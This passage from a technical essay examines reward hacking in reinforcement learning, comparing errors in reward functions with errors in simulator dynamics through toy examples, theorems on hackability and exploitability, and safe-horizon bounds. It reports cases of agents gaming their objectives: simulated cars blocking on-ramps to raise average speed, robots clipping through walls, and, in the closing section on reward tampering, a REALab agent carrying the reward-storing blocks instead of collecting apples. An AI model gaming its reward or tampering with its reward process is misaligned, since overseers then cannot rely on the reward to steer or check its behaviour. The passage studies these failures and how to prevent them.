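| 0.10 | 0.80 | Unhackable | −0.10 | Unhackable |
| 0.18 | 0.72 (a tie with walking) | Unhackable | −0.18 | Unhackable |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Hackable | −0.30 | Unhackable |
| 0.90 | 0 | Hackable | −0.90 | Unhackable |

The pair is hackable in the simulator if the true reward's penalty for clipping, c, is more than 0.18, which is the advantage clipping has over walking there. The threshold is the same for policies that mix the two actions. If the robot clips with probability p, the expected training reward is 0.72 + 0.18p and the expected true reward is 0.72 + (0.18 − c)p, so raising p increases the first and decreases the second exactly when c is more than 0.18.

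If the wall is solid, the same two rewards are unhackable whatever the charge, because walking scores highest under both. Hackability is therefore a property of two rewards *in an environment*. The charge needed to make the rewards hackable also depends on the physics. If the weak spot let the robot through only nine times in ten, clipping would be worth 0.81 before the charge, and any charge above 0.09 would make them hackable.

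In the simulator, a charge of exactly 0.90 makes walking worth 0.72 and clipping worth 0. The plain reward gives the same values when the wall is solid, so adding the charge to the reward function has the same effect on these values as making the wall solid.

A defender of the narrow view could say that the designer's true reward included a penalty for going through walls, which the designer forgot to write down, so the case is ordinary reward hacking. The calculation shows that the toy example can always be described this way, but it is less clear that the description matches anything the designer wanted. In the world the designer had in mind, walking beats clipping with or without a penalty, so the designer's wishes for that world don't determine c. The designer may not even object to clipping itself. If their concern is that the policy will crash a real robot into a wall, a penalty for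 clipping prevents the behaviour but misrepresents the reason for preventing it.

### How averaging hides the dynamics

Before comparing rewards, Skalse and colleagues average out any dependence on the next state s′:

R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

R(s, a) now depends on T, which is why a reward for *arriving* at Goal gave two different results for clipping in the toy example.

Suppose someone uses the simulator's average as the proxy reward and the intended average as the true reward, and compares the two in the simulator. Clipping is worth 1 under the proxy and 0 under the "true" reward, while walking is worth 0.8 under both. The pair is hackable, although the designer wrote only one rule and never changed it.

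Skalse and colleagues would not get this result, because they fix T first and would average both rewards with it. But someone who receives two finished tables of R(s, a) can't tell from the numbers alone whether they differ because two people want different things or because somebody averaged the same reward over different dynamics.

### Examples that fit the definition awkwardly

Some examples in Skalse and colleagues' own paper are hard to describe as a disagreement between two rewards. They introduce reward hacking with, among others, the case of an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The computers were part of the circuit's surroundings, not its score. Later they mention a simulated runner, the Half-Cheetah, that found a cartwheeling gait so much faster than earlier ones that it broke the simulator.

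The paper cites the runner to show that better optimisation can change behaviour suddenly, so the runner need not meet the paper's definition of reward hacking. The circuit is more of a problem, because the paper presents it as the kind of failure it is about to define. The circuit can fit the definition if we assume a true reward that penalises using outside signals, just as the robot can if we assume one that penalises clipping. But the theorems don't apply to the circuit until someone specifies that reward. The informal idea in the paper's introduction is wider than its formal definition, and people who cite the paper for both should notice the difference.

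### Correlated proxies

Another objection is that the definition is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. They point out that it treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They also say that hacking is far from guaranteed when a pair of rewards is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing two rewards are hackable doesn't tell us whether the policy that training produces performs well or badly.

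Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking meant to exclude absurd proxies. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but nobody would say it had hacked a reasonable proxy. They also want a threshold below which performance counts as bad enough to be reward hacking. They take both the test for proxies and the threshold from a reference policy, which they call the base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

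A proxy qualifies if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, has a lower true return than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human ones. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, the two are correlated. But the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The total penalty under the true reward was about 25 times the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator, a language model trained on a learned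 reward and a small grid world. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising it gave a worse true return than the reference policy.

Their claim that a proxy can meet Skalse and colleagues' condition only by being a rescaled version of the true reward is too strict as a general summary. It is nearly true for policy sets that contain an open set, but the cleaning robot has unhackable proxies that aren't rescalings.

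Laidlaw and colleagues also take the transition probabilities as given and measure the reference and optimised policies in the same environment. If the proxy and the true reward are identical, the best policy for the proxy is also the best for the true reward, so it can't do worse than the reference policy. No simulator bug, including the leaky wall, can then produce reward hacking under this definition either.

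The new definition does apply when the true reward includes a penalty for clipping. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the reference policy always walks. The true and proxy rewards differ only on the clip action, which the reference policy never takes, so their correlation under that policy is 1. Training on the proxy nevertheless produces a robot that clips, with a true value of −0.10 compared with 0.72 for walking. The definition deliberately allows a proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

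Laidlaw and colleagues go on to derive a remedy, which is to maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

R̃ is the proxy, and σ is its standard deviation under the reference policy. μ is a policy's visit counts, scaled to add up to 1, and J is scaled in the same way. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the reference policy's, and grows quickly when the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely does. A policy that scores higher than the reference policy on this objective provably has a higher true return too, as long as it does nothing that the reference policy never does. In the paper's experiments, penalising changes in visit counts worked better than the usual penalty on changes in action probabilities in all four environments where the two differ.

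If the reference policy clips through the wall once in a hundred attempts and the charge is again 1, the correlation is about 0.993. Switching to constant clipping raises the proxy return by 0.07 standard deviations but incurs a penalty of 0.38, so the robot does better by keeping its original behaviour. The remedy works even though the fault is a hole in the wall, because it penalises unusual behaviour whatever the cause.

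But the size of the penalty depends on r. A designer who says the reward is exactly right and only the physics is wrong would set r to 1. Then λ is 0, so there is no penalty and the robot clips through the wall. The penalty can prevent this only if the designer treats a fault in the physics as a reason to doubt the reward.

### Later work on the same footing

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop this approach or share its starting point. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward function that still has the required correlation with the proxy. The correlation puts no limit on how bad that reward can be where the reference policy never goes. If the reference policy always walks, training would have to treat clipping as possibly disastrous, and the robot would avoid it. Liu and colleagues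 report that their method gets better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in several environments. The method considers different reward functions when finding the worst case, but keeps the transition probabilities fixed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction g(s, a, s′) to the proxy reward. People compare runs of the agent trained on the proxy with runs of a reference policy and say which they prefer. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tries to lower the reward for the less preferred run rather than raise it for the other.

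They explicitly include agents that exploit a bug in their environment. In their account, the designer mispredicted which actions would bring the most reward, and the reward function was "over-optimistic" about those actions. For the leaky wall, people would presumably prefer the run in which the robot walks, and the method would learn a negative correction for getting from Start to Goal by clipping. That correction is the same as the charge c, except that nobody has to think of it beforehand, because people's reactions to the clipping show that the wall was meant to be solid.

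*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a simpler definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward is much greater than the true reward for some state and action. This doesn't require comparing policies. If the two rewards are the same function, the gap is zero everywhere, so exploiting a physics bug again doesn't count as reward hacking.

### Tasks without a true reward

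All these definitions assume a true reward function, known or not, that captures what the designer wants. Abel and colleagues, who treat reward as a way of conveying a task rather than as the task itself, show that such a function may not exist. They consider tasks given as sets of acceptable policies, partial orderings of policies, or partial orderings of trajectories (records of what happened in a run). For each form, they prove that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

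Their simplest case has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and a reward that expressed the task would make both optimal and every other policy worse. But if both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because the best action in one state doesn't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. A policy that uses the same action in both states is then optimal too.

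Another of their examples is a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was going, and its position doesn't show that. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition for tasks of this kind. A set of policies is the optimal set for some reward only if you can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination.

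Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. In a two-state environment, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies came from any reward function. Abel and colleagues randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them.

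This matters for the broad view because a designer who controls the simulator can change more than the reward. For example, adding the robot's heading to the state would let a reward penalise turning back on the grid. However, Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, including the two-state task, no combination of reward and transition function expresses the task if the states and actions stay the same.

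They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. They conclude that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. The leaky wall is a milder case, because one reward works in both environments. A reward of 1 for being in Goal, with a penalty of more than 0.18 for clipping, ranks walking above clipping both in the simulator and with a solid wall. But a designer who believed that the wall was solid had no reason to add the penalty.

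## Theorems on errors in the dynamics and how they relate to errors in the reward

A penalty for clipping treats a fault in the physics as if it were a fault in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) instead keeps the reward fixed and compares two sets of dynamics. Its "world models" are rules that predict what follows from an action, usually neural networks trained on data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model depends on its data and on how well it generalises. The first paper's theorems do not depend on this difference, so they apply equally to handwritten physics code.

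### One reward under two sets of dynamics

Skalse and colleagues left the reward blank in their description of an MDP. The 2026 paper leaves the dynamics blank instead:

(S, A, _, I, R, γ)

Two sets of dynamics T and T′ are *exploitable*, relative to a policy set Π and this incomplete MDP, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J_T is the value of a policy when the world runs on T. This is the definition of hackability with dynamics in place of rewards. The paper's name for the shared pattern, in which two value functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order, is a *value inversion*.

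The leaky wall example fits the definition as stated. Let T be the simulator's dynamics and T′ the intended dynamics. Clipping scores higher than walking under T (0.90 to 0.72) but lower under T′ (0 to 0.72), so the pair (T, T′) is exploitable. This holds without assuming that the designer intended a penalty and forgot to write it down.

The definition is wider than the word "exploitation" suggests. Suppose a simulated floor is too slippery, so that walking reaches the goal only half the time and is worth 0.45 instead of the 0.72 it is worth under the intended dynamics. A ladder route is worth 0.54 under both. The ladder is then better than walking in the simulator but worse under the intended dynamics, which makes the two sets of dynamics exploitable. Yet a robot that takes the ladder hasn't exploited anything, because the simulator's error only made walking look worse than it is.

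Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe the more usual formalisation, in which exploitation means that the model overestimates the return. They write this as

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C

where η̂ is a policy's return in the model, η is its return in the real environment, and C limits the overestimate. For the leaky wall, C must be at least 0.90. For the slippery floor it can be 0, because that simulator overestimates nothing. The two definitions also differ in the other direction. If the wall is solid but the simulated robot never trips, the simulator overestimates walking by 0.18 and still ranks it above clipping.

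*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that hackability doesn't show whether training will find the bad policy. The same objection applies to exploitability.

### Why almost every inaccurate simulator is exploitable

Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hacking on large policy sets has a counterpart for dynamics. But their proof doesn't carry over, because it relies on value being linear in the reward, and value is not linear in the dynamics.

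Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends on a platform and stays on from one step to the next with probability q. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9q), which is 1 if the robot always falls off after the first step and 10 if it never does. At q = 0.5, halfway between these two dynamics, the value is about 1.8, well below the average of 5.5. This is because the probability of staying on for t more steps is q^t, so long stays are likely only when q is close to 1. By contrast, if the dynamics are fixed, a policy's value under the average of two reward functions is always the average of its values under each.

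Transition probabilities are more constrained than rewards because they can't be negative and must add up to 1. The proof that a reward always has an unhackable partner when the policy set is finite works by gradually changing the reward into its negative. This step isn't possible for transition probabilities, since their negatives aren't valid probabilities.

The old argument does work for policies that can depend on the whole history of a run. Such a policy can in effect toss a coin at the start to decide which of two other policies to follow, so its value is the average of theirs under any dynamics. The 2026 paper needs a new proof for ordinary policies, which depend only on the current state.

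The new proof holds the reward and the dynamics fixed and treats value as a function of the policy. The value of each state is its expected reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives the policy's value as a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Such a function is smooth, and its values on any small region determine its values everywhere else.

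If policies are treated as points in a space, the gradient of a value function at a policy is the direction in which value increases fastest. When the gradients of two value functions point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. The policies a small step forward and a small step back along the direction of that change form an inverted pair. In the toy example, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions at every policy. Clipping one percentage point more often gains 0.0018 in the simulator and loses 0.0072 under the intended dynamics.

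The paper proves that if the two gradients instead point the same way wherever neither is zero, the two orderings are identical. Agreement on a small patch of the map extends to the whole map, because the functions are ratios of polynomials. Since the gradients are parallel, the height in the second landscape stays constant along each contour line of the first. Each contour is in one piece, because it is a flat slice through a convex set when the policies are written as visit counts. Each height in the first landscape therefore corresponds to a single height in the second, and the two rise together.

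Any two non-trivial, non-equivalent value functions have a value inversion on any policy set that contains an open set. The proof applies whether the functions differ because of their rewards or their dynamics, so the older theorem about reward hacking is a special case. As in that theorem, restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent value inversions.

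This makes exploitability a weak criticism of a simulator. A friction coefficient that is wrong in the third decimal place is enough to make a simulator exploitable if it changes the policy ordering at all. So is the difference between two physics engines that both work well. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas a physics engine works with continuous positions and speeds. The paper leaves the continuous case to future work.

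### Finite sets of policies

A designer might hope to escape by considering only a few policies. This can work. Suppose, in another constructed example, that a robot starts outside a workshop and chooses whether to enter or stay out. Inside, it either tidies, which earns 1, or breaks things, which costs 1, and then the episode ends. Staying out is supposed to end the episode immediately, but in the simulator a faulty door puts the robot in the workshop whatever it chooses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four deterministic policies have these values:

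| First choice | Behaviour if inside | Value as intended | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Tidy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stay out | Tidy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Stay out | Break things | 0 | −0.90 |
| Enter | Break things | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The two columns have different ties, but they never put two policies in opposite order, so the pair is unexploitable on these four policies. It becomes exploitable once policies can choose at random. A robot that enters one time in ten and tidies nine times in ten is worth 0.72 in the simulator and 0.07 as intended. One that always enters and tidies eight times in ten is worth 0.54 in both. The first robot therefore ranks above the second in the simulator, which reverses the intended order.

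For any finite set of policies, there are two rewards that are unhackable without being equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no corresponding guarantee for dynamics, because in some problems the dynamics make no difference. If the discount factor is 0, only the first step counts. If neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state, it doesn't matter where the agent goes.

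Even after excluding such cases, the paper finds a counterexample. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and each state has a right action, which earns 1, and a wrong action, which earns 0. One policy is always right, a second is always wrong, and a third is right only in the first state. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy is worth 10 and the second 0 under any dynamics. The third is worth between 0.5 and 9.5, because the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The three policies therefore have the same ranking under any dynamics, so no pair of dynamics can be unexploitable and also disagree about the ranking.

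In the counterexample, all dynamics rank the three policies the same way, so no error in the physics can mislead anyone about their ranking. This is more benign than the paper suggests when it introduces the result by remarking that exploitation persists in finite policy sets. The paper leaves open how to tell, in general, which finite sets allow a harmless disagreement.

### Turning a physics error into a reward error

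The paper's Proposition 3 is the result most relevant to the dispute between the broad and narrow views. For every pair of dynamics T and T′ that is exploitable under a reward R, there is a second reward R′ such that R and R′ are hackable under T. So every inversion caused by an error in the dynamics has a counterpart caused by an error in the reward.

The proof takes a few lines. Let π be the policy that wins under T and π′ the one that wins under T′. Define R′ as the difference between their visit counts under T:

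R′(s, a) = F(s, a; π′) − F(s, a; π)

A policy's value is the sum of rewards times visit counts, so the advantage of π′ over π under this new reward is

Σ R′(s, a) · [F(s, a; π′) − F(s, a; π)] = Σ [F(s, a; π′) − F(s, a; π)]²

π and π′ have different values under R, so their visit counts must differ. At least one term in the sum of squares is therefore nonzero, which makes the sum positive. So R ranks π higher and R′ ranks π′ higher, which makes the rewards hackable.

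For the leaky wall, π is clipping, π′ is walking, and the visit counts come from the simulator. Treat Goal and End as having one action each, since the choice there makes no difference. Subtracting the counts for clipping from those for walking gives:

| State and action | Walk | Clip | Constructed reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, walk | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Start, clip | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.90 | −0.18 |
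| End | 8.28 | 8.10 | +0.18 |

Under R′, walking is worth 2.36 in the simulator and clipping 0.30, so walking scores higher, as guaranteed. But R′ also penalises the robot for reaching the goal and rewards it for every step after the episode ends, which no designer would want. The penalty arises because a clipping robot reaches the goal more often than a walking one, so the subtraction leaves a negative reward there.

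The damage shows as soon as the robot has other options. Add a door that always leads to the goal in both worlds, and the option of giving up, which leads straight to End. Neither of the original policies uses these actions, so R′ gives 0 for taking them:

| Policy | Value as the designer intended | Value in the simulator under R′ | Value in the simulator with a charge of 0.90 for clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
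| Door | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Walk | 0.72 | 2.36 | 0.72 |
| Give up | 0 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Clip | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

R′ ranks giving up above using the door. The simple penalty for clipping reproduces all four intended values, but Proposition 3 doesn't lead to that penalty, because it guarantees only that one pair of policies will swap order in the ranking.

Even that guarantee is less informative than it sounds, because the negative of the original reward R also satisfies it. If R ranks clipping above walking in the simulator, −R ranks walking above clipping, so R and −R are hackable. The same argument works for any two policies with different values, whether or not the physics is wrong. The proof uses the intended dynamics only to choose which two policies to swap. Proposition 3 is therefore correct, but it can't show that the designer of the leaky wall "really" made a mistake in the reward.

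Recovering the whole intended ordering is harder, and sometimes no reward on the existing states and actions can do it. In the simulator with the faulty workshop door, the first choice has no effect on where the robot goes. The value of a policy is therefore the reward for its first choice, plus 0.9 times the reward for what it does inside, plus a constant. If the robot would tidy inside, the designer wants it to enter, so entering must carry a higher reward than staying out. But then entering also scores higher if the robot would break things inside, and in that case the designer wants it to stay out.

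This problem concerns the full ordering of behaviours, and is a case of the general limit that Abel and colleagues found on what Markov rewards can express. Skalse and colleagues note that for any desired behaviour, some reward makes it optimal. Here, a reward for entering and tidying would do that, but it would still rank suboptimal robots incorrectly, which matters if training stops early.

The converse of Proposition 3 is false, because some pairs of rewards are hackable in a way that no change to the dynamics can reproduce. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing a red button and the other gives 1 for pressing a blue button, in any state, and suppose one policy always presses red and the other always presses blue. With a discount factor of 0.9, the red and blue policies have returns of 10 and 0 under the first reward, and 0 and 10 under the second. The two rewards are therefore hackable,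 but no change to the dynamics can give the blue policy a higher return than the red one under the first reward, because each policy receives the same reward in every state.

### Corrections that use the intended dynamics

A reward can compensate for bad physics in a more useful way if the correction takes the intended dynamics into account. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, did this six years before Proposition 3. Their method trains a policy in a source world, such as a simulator, for use in a target world with the same reward but different dynamics. To the ordinary reward it adds

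Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the state the agent actually reached. If the step was equally likely in both worlds, the correction is 0. If it was likely in the simulator and unlikely in the target, the correction is a penalty. One of their own examples is an obstacle that exists in the target and not in the source, where the penalty teaches the agent to go round.

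Eysenbach and colleagues assume that anything that can happen in the target can also happen in the source. The toy example violates this assumption because the simulated robot never hits the wall. Suppose instead that the weak spot stops the robot once in a hundred attempts, and the intended wall lets it through once in a thousand. Passing through the wall then incurs a penalty of log(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9, while walking incurs none.

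They also prove that if the best policy for the target does about as well in the source, then training on the corrected reward yields a policy close to the best for the target. (Their measure of return includes a bonus for randomness.) Walking satisfies this condition in the toy example because it is worth 0.72 in both worlds. The condition fails for the opposite kind of bug, where the simulator has a wall and the real building has a door. The robot can't go through the door in training, so no penalty can teach it to do so.

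*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) uses the correction only as a first step, to produce runs in the source world that resemble the best runs in the target world. The second step is to train a policy to imitate those runs.

Such a correction changes the reward, as proponents of the narrow view recommend, but it consists of information about the physics. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it by training two classifiers to distinguish steps in the source from steps in the target, which requires some experience of the target. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) makes the reward's dependence on the dynamics explicit for systems that learn both from data. It proposes training the dynamics model first and then fitting the reward model to its predictions, including the mistaken ones. The best combination may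 even include a less accurate dynamics model, if a reward model can be fitted to it more closely.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier May 2026 paper, argues for repairing the dynamics directly. It considers an agent in a maze whose learned world model lets it clip through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. Someone asked which run is better at the task may well choose the shorter one, and a reward learned from such answers would reinforce the exploit. If asked which run is more physically realistic, the same person would probably reject the shorter one, because walls are solid.

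This is a problem for the preference-based method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which would fix the leaky wall only if people objected to the clipping. Whether they object may depend on the wording of the question.

RENEW uses the answers about realism to adjust the transition probabilities. The questions are most often about the steps where the model's predictions are least certain. With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted steps in a set of 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would do.

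### How far ahead to trust an inaccurate simulator

Since almost any error makes a simulator exploitable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also introduces a tolerance, ε. Two sets of dynamics are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies ranks in opposite order under them, with a margin of more than ε under each. For the leaky wall, the margins are 0.18 in the simulator and 0.72 under the intended dynamics, so these dynamics are ε-exploitable only when ε is below 0.18.

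A guarantee then requires some measure of how wrong the simulator is. The paper uses

δ = ½ · max over s, a of Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T′(s′ | s, a)|

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the largest share of probability that the two rules assign differently after any single action. It is 0 for identical dynamics and 1 if, after some action, the two rules never lead to the same state.

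The link from δ to value is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version for rewards between 0 and 1. In the present notation, the value of a policy in two MDPs differs by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

where ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 10ε_R + 90δ. An error of 0.01 in the rewards can therefore change a policy's value by at most 0.1, but the same error in the dynamics might change it by 0.9. A wrong reward is wrong for one step, whereas a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong place for the rest of the run.

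The original lemma exaggerates the effect of large errors. With δ = 1 it allows a difference of 90, although no policy can be worth more than 10. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which adds a fresh error of δ at every step until more than all of the probability is in the wrong place. They track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. When the rewards are correct, this gives the smallest possible bound:

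B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), with h = 1/(1 − γ)

Here h is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps before discounting makes the rest negligible. At h = 10, B is 0.83 for δ = 0.01 and 9 for δ = 1. Lobel and Parr add that the best policy for an inaccurate model loses at most twice this error when run in the true MDP.

The safe-horizon theorem follows quickly. Suppose T ranks π above π′ by more than ε, and T′ ranks them the other way by more than ε. Moving from one world to the other must then change the values of the two policies by more than 2ε between them. The lemma limits each change to B, so B must be greater than ε. If B is at most ε, no such reversal can happen. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest safe horizon:

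H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most an agent can earn in a single step, and a dynamics error of 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11. A discount factor of 0.9, with its horizon of 10, is just within the limit. At 0.99 the horizon is 100, and the same simulator could reverse a ranking by a margin of almost 50. For the same tolerance, other errors give:

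| Dynamics error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |

A simulator needs to be about a hundred times more accurate to support a horizon ten times as long. The paper gives √(ε/δ) as a slightly overcautious rule of thumb.

The last row describes the leaky wall. Clipping always leads to Goal in the simulator and never does under the intended dynamics. This one bug makes δ equal to 1, however large and accurate the rest of the simulator is. At δ = 1 the formula reduces to H = 1 + ε, so a horizon of 10 requires a tolerance of 9 on a scale with a maximum of 10. The actual reversal in the toy example is 0.18.

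No theorem that uses only δ can give a tighter bound. The paper proves this with two dynamics that differ by swapping the effects of two actions. One action keeps the agent where it earns 1 per step, and the other may send it away permanently. With δ = 1 and a horizon of 10, the two policies are worth 10 and 1 under one dynamics and 1 and 10 under the other, so each policy's value changes by exactly 9. A harmless error, such as a gap in a wall, can have the same δ as a fatal swap of the controls.

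The paper's numerical examples, all at a horizon of 10, show that δ is a poor guide to the size of the largest reversal in a particular case. One pair of dynamics has a δ of 0.81, a largest reversal of 0.66 and a theorem threshold of 8.79. A second pair has a smaller δ of 0.64 but a much larger reversal of 4.35, with a threshold of 8.52. A third has a δ of 0.14, no reversal and a threshold of 5.58. These examples are consistent with the conclusion of Wang and colleagues' survey of world models that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety.

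An average error would be less pessimistic than a maximum but, like the reality gap of Aljalbout and colleagues, it can miss the hole. As a compromise, Frauenknecht and colleagues use the worst error *within the region where the agent relies on the model*, and they end simulated runs that leave this region. In the toy example, a region that excludes clipping has an error of 0.

Someone still has to find where the simulator's dynamics are wrong first. Frauenknecht and colleagues train several networks on the same environment and distrust the model where the networks disagree, usually because data are scarce there. A hand-written physics engine provides no such signal, because it computes a single answer whether or not that answer is accurate.

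Because δ is a maximum, fixing most of a model's errors may not improve its guarantee. If a maze model predicts 97 percent of steps correctly but assigns a probability near 1 to wrong outcomes on the rest, δ is still close to 1. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the connection between lower prediction error and formal guarantees to future work.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study how much of the difference in return comes from errors in the reward and how much from errors in the dynamics. Their bound on this difference has a term for each, as the simulation lemma does. It measures error in the dynamics by distance, so predicting a position one centimetre off counts for less than one metre off. The bound held in all 525 configurations they tested, but it was typically about 65 times the actual difference.

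Their bound also assumes that small changes in state or action only slightly change what happens next. This assumption fits walls poorly, because a robot that aims at a hole in the wall goes through, while one that aims slightly to the side hits the wall and stops.

### Judging reward and dynamics together

The theorem on value inversions holds for any two non-trivial, non-equivalent value functions, including a pair that differs in both reward and dynamics. It therefore applies when comparing the whole MDP a designer built with the one the designer meant. A natural way to formalise the broad view is to count a set-up as misspecified if the two MDPs rank some pair of policies in opposite order.

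On this test, an error in the reward and an error in the dynamics can cancel out. With a penalty of 0.90 for clipping, every policy has the same value in the leaky simulator as it has with a solid wall and the plain reward, so there is no inversion. Yet the two rewards are hackable in the simulator, and the two sets of dynamics are exploitable under the plain reward. A designer who checked the reward and the dynamics separately would therefore find two faults, even though the set-up ranks every policy correctly.

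That supports one claim of the broad view, that a reward can be right or wrong only in combination with the dynamics it is used with. The workshop supports it too, because no change to the reward alone could have repaired the ordering there. A defender of the narrow view can't claim that every fault in the physics is really a missing term in the reward.

The theorems do not require calling the dynamics part of the specification. Every proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* would still hold if the paper swapped the names "task" and "environment", which it gives to its two incomplete MDPs. The distinction between dynamics and reward still matters, because errors in the dynamics compound over time in a way that errors in the reward don't, and some disagreements about reward have no equivalent in the dynamics.

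The definition of exploitability is also symmetric. It shows that the leaky simulator T and the solid-walled world T′ disagree, but it would apply unchanged if the designer had wanted a wall that robots can pass through. Someone therefore has to specify that T′ is the intended world and T is the mistake.

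## Reward tampering and the need for an intended model

The leaky wall changes where the robot can go, but not its reward function. In reward tampering, the agent uses the environment's dynamics to change its own reward. This can happen even when the simulator's physics is perfectly accurate.

### Where the reward comes from

Sutton and Barto count anything an agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment, although they sit inside its body. They also place the computation of reward in the environment, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Since the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, the agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve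 it.

For a physical machine, somebody has to make sure this rule holds. The agent acts on the environment, so putting the reward computation there doesn't protect it from the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point about general-purpose AI agents, whose environment includes the computer that stores their rewards.

An agent that can rewrite its reward program can still be modelled as an MDP if the state includes the program's memory, because a fixed function then maps states to rewards. But the reward the agent maximises no longer specifies the task the designer wants done.

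Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a 3D simulator, *REALab*, to study reward tampering. The agent is supposed to collect apples, and it receives its reward only through physical objects in the same room. A pair of blocks stores the reward as the distance between them along one axis. At every step, a program moves one block to the correct distance, and the agent then reads the result. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving a block changed the reading far more than any apple did.

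The problem here was that the agent could tamper with the connection between the physics engine and the reward function. Both worked correctly, since blocks are supposed to move when something carries them and the reward program wrote the correct number every time.

### Observed and intended reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) formalize such cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "reward process" for everything that produces the agent's reward. This usually includes an implemented reward function (typically a program on a nearby computer), the sensor data the program takes as input, and perhaps a way for the user to update the program.

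Their model gives the reward function adjustable parameters, written Θ, and distinguishes two rewards in each state Sₜ:

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Θₜ is the set of parameters in use at step t, and Θ* is the set that would encourage the intended task. The agent receives only the observed reward. An additional transition rule gives the probability of the next parameters, Θₜ₊₁, which can depend on both the agent's action and the user's corrections.

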